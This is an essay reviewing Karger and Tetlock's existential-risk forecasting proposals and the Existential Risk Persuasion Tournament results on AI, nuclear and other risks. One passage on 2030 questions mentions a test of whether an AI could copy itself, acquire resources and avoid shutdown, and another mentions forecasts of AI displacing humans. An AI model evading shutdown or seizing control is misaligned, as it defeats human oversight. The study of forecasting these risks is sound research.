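To compare policies, Karger and colleagues would ask forecasters to assume that a government adopts each policy immediately, all else equal, as in the COVID-19 study. Forecasters are more often asked what will happen if a government adopts a policy by some date, but their answers then mix the policy's effects with the reasons for adopting it.

The distortion can be large. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a dangerous period with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance of a calm period with a 1% risk. A policy would halve the risk in either case, but governments have an 80% chance of adopting it in a dangerous period and a 10% chance in a calm one. An accurate forecaster would put the risk at 3.5% if governments adopt the policy and about 1.5% if they don't. The policy looks harmful because governments mostly adopt it in dangerous periods. If the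 question instead specifies immediate implementation, the forecaster compares a risk of 1.4% with the policy to 2.8% without it.

Nobody can ever score such a forecast, because no government can adopt a policy instantly and leave everything else unchanged. Karger and colleagues accept that shared misconceptions are therefore a bigger problem here than in the contest over explanations. They hope that better questions and explanations from the earlier stages will reduce this problem.

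Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock measure a policy's effect by absolute risk mitigation, which is the risk without the policy minus the risk with it. Their printed equation reverses the two terms, which would give useful policies negative scores. Halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 counts 100 times as much as halving a risk of 1 in 100,000. Dividing by cost then shows which policy reduces risk most per dollar.

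A less efficient policy is sometimes the better choice. Karger and colleagues imagine three policies: one reduces a risk by 1% and costs $1 million, another reduces it by 2% for $100 million, and the third reduces it by 5% for $1 billion. The first is by far the most efficient, but an official who can choose only one policy and spend up to $100 million reduces the risk most by choosing the second. The official then pays an extra $99 million for the second percentage point, which makes sense only if the money has no better use.

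In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues applied much of this approach to nuclear weapons. They asked roughly 150 nuclear experts and superforecasters how six policies would change the risk of a nuclear catastrophe killing at least ten million people by 2045. They asked separately how likely governments were to adopt each policy. The median expert put the risk at 5% and thought that a secure communications network between nuclear powers would cut it by a quarter. The median superforecaster put the risk at 1% and expected the network to cut it by 15%.

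Those relative effects are fairly close, but the absolute effects differ more than eightfold, at about 1.25 percentage points for the experts and 0.15 for the superforecasters. The experts thought that $500 million would raise the chance of adoption from 15% to 25%, and the superforecasters thought it would raise it from 10% to 18%. These medians imply that the money would reduce the risk by about 1 in 800 on the experts' figures and 1 in 8,000 on the superforecasters'. Two groups can therefore agree on which policy is best and still disagree greatly about whether it is worth paying for.

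### The projected gain

Karger and colleagues illustrate the possible benefits with a 10% risk that a biological catastrophe wipes out humanity by 2100. They suppose that a policy-maker who follows one trusted expert's advice reduces this to 8%, a gain of two percentage points. They then multiply that gain by a factor for each part of their method:

- 1.2 for having teams predict each other's estimates of policy effects
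- 1.25 for better explanations
- 1.1 for better questions
- 1.3 for better forecasts

The reduction in risk is 0.02 × 1.2 × 1.25 × 1.1 × 1.3 ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. The risk falls to 5.7% instead of 8%, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock calculate that an extra 2.3% chance of saving a billion lives would save 23 million lives on average.

The factors are guesses, and the calculation also assumes that each improvement increases the benefit of the others. If the four percentage gains were added instead, the total would be 3.7 points. Some of the gains may also overlap, since better questions are partly meant to produce better forecasts. Better information can't reduce a risk by more than the best available policy would. If no affordable policy cuts the risk by more than 2.5 points, improving the forecasts can add at most half a point to the reduction the trusted expert achieved.

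### If long-range accuracy falls to chance

Critics may object that nobody can see far enough ahead for any of this to help. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasts don't need to reach very far. They define the usefulness of a forecast as its accuracy multiplied by its "rapidity of delivery", by which they mean how much time it leaves to act. A perfect forecast of a disaster tomorrow is useless, and so is a random guess about 2100. If *t* is the number of years ahead, they assume

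Accuracy = short-term accuracy × *d*^√*t*

Rapidity = log √(1 + *t*) + 0.1

A lower *d* means that accuracy fades faster. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock use 0.75 for forecasters who must wait for real outcomes and 0.9 for those who get quick feedback through reciprocal scoring. The table sets short-term accuracy at 1 and uses base-10 logarithms, which keep rapidity between 0 and 1 over fifty years.

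| Years ahead | Rapidity | Accuracy, fast decay | Usefulness, fast decay | Accuracy, slow decay | Usefulness, slow decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 24 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Forecasts are most useful about 6 years ahead if accuracy fades quickly, and about 24 years ahead if it fades slowly. Karger and colleagues give the ranges as 5 to 10 and 20 to 40 years. A 50-year forecast is less than half as useful as a 6-year one if accuracy fades quickly, but almost as useful as a 24-year one if it fades slowly. The case for concentrating on short forecasts therefore depends on accuracy fading quickly, and it is weaker if reciprocal scoring works as well as its inventors hope.

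There is little evidence about how fast accuracy falls at longer ranges. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a review published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that past forecasts were often too vague to score and rarely included probabilities. The best direct evidence comes from *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage at short range. According to McCaslin and colleagues' summary of the study, experts still beat simple extrapolation at 25 years on some types of question, but were much less accurate than at two years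 or less.

These results suggest that no single value of *d* fits every subject. They may be too encouraging, because Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly to give forecasters "a sporting chance". The samples were also small, and the forecasters had little time to think.

If accuracy does fade quickly, Karger and colleagues would treat human survival as a series of challenges lasting five to ten years each. Officials would forecast the next few years, act, see what happened and forecast again. Karger and colleagues support this with an economic model by Millner and Heyen, in which policy-makers can replace long-run forecasts with short-run ones without losing too much, as long as they can still adjust their decisions as new data arrive. Extinction is the clearest case in which they can't adjust, so the approach requires dangers to give some warning and policies to work before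 the danger arrives. Karger and colleagues note that a ban on risky virus research might help within months, while funding for AI alignment research could take much longer.

Officials who look ahead only a few years at a time should also remember that small risks add up. Tetlock and colleagues calculate the risk over *T* periods as 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*, where *f* is the risk in each period. A 1% risk per decade may seem tolerable, but it comes to 9.6% over a century, and people tend to underestimate how quickly such risks accumulate.

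Short forecasts also can't fully replace long-range judgment. A forecaster can learn by 2030 whether AI systems have cut people off from their money, but the tree is useful only if the forecaster can also estimate how much that event changes the risk of extinction by 2100. That estimate is a forecast about 2100, so nobody can check it in 2030.

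## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the forecasts of AI risk

Karger and Tetlock began trying parts of their proposal in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in June 2022, five months after first posting it on SSRN. The tournament ran until October with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk in general. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Karger and Tetlock help to run, published the results in July 2023 and summarized them in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

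### How the tournament worked

Participants debated 59 questions, many of which covered several dates. The institute's later accuracy study counts 172 in all. Karger said in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *#200* (2024), that everyone had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Despite its name, the tournament did not ask about outcomes that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects but leave most people alive.

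The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts. Next, the organizers combined these into mixed teams, and finally each team saw the other teams' forecasts. By the end, participants had written about five million words of argument.

Short-run forecasts could earn bonuses under a proper scoring rule, and the organizers set money aside to pay them in 2024 and 2030. On long-run questions, forecasters could win money by closely predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. They also gave their own estimates, which earned nothing and became the headline risk figures. The main danger of reciprocal scoring is that forecasters will move their own estimates toward the median they expect, and they had no reason to do that here. But no scoring rule directly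 rewarded effort or honesty on those estimates. Because everyone faced the same incentives, the XPT can't show whether paying people to predict each other improved their forecasts.

The organizers also paid for good explanations, but teammates chose the winners by voting for the most useful comments. The 2022 proposal would have rewarded explanations that made readers more accurate, whereas teammates can vote for one that is merely convincing. The XPT left out the proposed contests for questions and policies. The organizers wrote the questions themselves, and McCaslin and colleagues tested conditional trees in a separate study. Karger says the XPT also asked for probabilities in the standard way, without special help for very small ones.

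### The estimates for 2100

The table gives the median forecasts at the end of the tournament. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in the relevant field, though only about ten people were nuclear specialists.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2% | 6 |
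| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

Karger takes the agreement on natural causes as a sign that experts don't exaggerate every small probability. That is reasonable, but both groups could start from the same data on past asteroid impacts when forecasting natural risks, so their agreement is weak evidence of how either group handles a risk with no such record.

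The two groups disagreed much less about how fast AI would advance than about its effects. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster by 2060. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters and experts estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming that AI able to replace human labor cheaply and fully would arrive by 2070. Superforecasters put the risk at 1%, and experts put it at 6%. So most of the disagreement remained even when both groups assumed the same deadline.

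### Why few people changed their minds

Before any discussion, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction from AI was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger puts little weight even on this change. The usual significance test assumes independent forecasts, and news about AI during those months may have changed the forecasts more than the debate did.

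Dropout makes the change harder to interpret. Only 39 of the 80 experts (49%) completed all four stages, compared with 72 of the 89 superforecasters (81%). Karger calls this a big problem for measuring changes of mind but a smaller one for the final estimates, because those who stayed changed their forecasts little, and those who left probably would have done the same.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation. Ideal reasoners who shared their evidence for four months should have moved closer together, but people who look mainly for evidence that they are right would not, especially when they can't be proven wrong for decades. In line with this explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated other people's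 long-run forecasts of AI risk.

Both findings also have more charitable explanations. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that it is hard to distinguish a flat line from the start of an exponential curve. People with strong evidence of danger can reasonably assume that others have found some of it, and they will overestimate those people's forecasts if that assumption is wrong. People who wrongly dismiss a risk also go uncorrected when there is no feedback, so we can't tell from the lack of feedback which side is mistaken.

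Some participants blamed the debate itself. In comments on the institute's announcement, one said that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated disagreements. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, thought some were excellent and compared others to "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". Karger would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure.

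### A longer argument about AI

A follow-up study in April and May 2023 gave participants a better chance to persuade each other. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports on 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

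The skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave a reason unrelated to the debate, which was that policy-makers and the public had started to pay attention after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarize the other side's arguments well, so a lack of thorough debate probably wasn't the main reason forecasters in the XPT failed to converge. The organizers chose these participants because they disagreed, so the medians don't represent the views of experts or superforecasters in general.

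The participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

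The expected change is so small partly because consistent forecasters can't expect their own estimates to rise or fall on average. Each side can therefore expect the gap to close only if it expects the other side to move. The skeptics thought there was about a 1% chance of such a finding, which would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to about 1%. So even a concerned participant who was sure that METR would find these abilities could expect the skeptics to close less than one percentage point of the gap. Any further narrowing would have to come from concerned participants, who said they would worry less if 2030 arrived without such a finding.

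The two sides agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within a thousand years. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and a large fall in well-being, so the agreement comes partly from a broader definition of harm and doesn't show that the skeptics expect the same disaster later.

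The median concerned participant predicted that AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic predicted 2450. The skeptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and they were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. For both groups, one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030.

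They may disagree less about what to do. Several skeptics considered a 1% risk very high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. In the XPT's surveys, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of a hypothetical extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks.

### Does skill at predicting others show good judgment?

In the XPT, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.09%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. If predicting others' forecasts well is a sign of good judgment, this is a reason to trust the lower estimates.

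But the same pattern could arise without a difference in judgment, because people tend to assume that others think somewhat as they do. Suppose one forecaster believes the risk is 0.4%, another believes it is 10%, and both predict other people's median by moving their own figure halfway toward 1%. They predict 0.7% and 5.5%. The superforecasters' median is 0.38%, so the first forecaster misses by 0.32 percentage points and the second by 5.12. If penalties grow with the square of the error, as in the original proposal, the second forecaster's penalty is about 250 times as large, although both used the same rule.

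The two would do about equally well at predicting the experts' median of 3%, with errors of 2.3 and 2.5 points. The XPT's results were similar in that superforecasters predicted superforecasters' forecasts better than experts did, but the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are also a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other. A real difference in skill is still possible, but the finding that worried participants overestimated others' forecasts adds little independent evidence for it, because it is largely the same pattern measured another way.

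To separate skill from similarity, researchers need questions with known answers. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, does not report whether people who were good at predicting others' forecasts in 2022 were also more accurate on these questions. Of the tests currently possible with the XPT, that comparison would be the most direct test of the 2022 proposal.

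### How accurate the short-run forecasts were

Superforecasters and experts working in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favored such formulas. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

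In the study, both groups underestimated AI's results on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On average, experts had given the actual results a 24.6% chance and superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had thought 8.6% likely and superforecasters 2.3%. AI mathematics has since moved far beyond school contests. In November 2026, a committee of outside experts accepted an AI proof from OpenAI that settles half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of hard questions in mathematics.

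The experts' lead on the Olympiad question is 1.32 (the natural logarithm of 8.6/2.3) under the logarithmic rule that Karger and colleagues recommend. This is some reason to give AI experts more weight on the speed of AI progress. But all four results depend on the same unexpectedly fast progress, so they are closer to one independent success than to four.

Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, but their forecasts there were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts' better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a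 general optimism about new technology that happened to be right about AI.

People who were more accurate on the 38 questions did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-run risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. Short-run accuracy therefore didn't help identify whose estimates for 2100 to trust. But the test was weak, because Karger had already found that the most and least worried thirds of participants made similar short-run forecasts about AI, and questions on which people agree can't show which side is right.

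The questions that resolve in 2030 may be more useful. For example, experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters a 1% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

### Who took part, and how the organizers asked

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in the movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity, so critics suspect that the experts' median forecast partly reflects who was recruited. The organizers drew the experts from more than 500 applicants, whom they found partly through their own professional networks. Karger accepts that this was a convenience sample and would prefer to sample from a defined population next time.

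Karger's main reply is that the experts' estimates resemble those in earlier work. This helps only if the earlier samples didn't overrepresent worried people in the same way. Selection may also have lowered the experts' estimates, since some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to join. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks were not real, so those who took part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

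A more representative sample of AI researchers might give lower estimates of risk, but these would not necessarily be more accurate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. They may be less worried because they don't know the arguments, or they may not have studied them because they weren't worried.

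How the organizers asked for probabilities may matter even more. In a separate survey, several hundred members of the public gave medians of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The organizers then showed them the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, a 600,000-fold drop for the latter.

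Examples can help people who have no feel for small numbers. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The correct figure is about 1 in 50,000. But examples can also replace one arbitrary number with another. When the organizers removed the rarest events from the public's list, several people chose the lowest remaining example. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely.

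An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, argued that the effect would be smaller among XPT participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that even a much smaller effect could change the results completely. If asking for odds lowered superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold, their median for extinction from AI would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. As of September 2024, the institute had not run the test on either group.

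The XPT's background material on AI gave the experts and superforecasters their own starting point. It listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The confidence intervals around the published medians don't account for any of these problems. They show how precisely the tournament measured the median opinion of people like its participants, and that measurement can be precise even if everyone is badly wrong.

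*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that governments should not rely on such estimates at all. The essay does not object to forecasting AI risk as academic research. But some policies place heavy burdens on particular people, such as restrictions on companies that want to release their AI models openly. Governments owe those people a justification they can examine, and a forecaster's subjective probability doesn't provide one.

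Karger agrees that policy-makers need explanations as well as numbers. But people who argue for or against a policy already assume that the risk is large or small, usually without saying how large, and published forecasts let others see and challenge that assumption. Karger advises trying both the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates to see whether the decision changes. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy did this to assess whether faster scientific progress is worth the added danger of biological catastrophe. The results depended heavily on which group's estimates he used.
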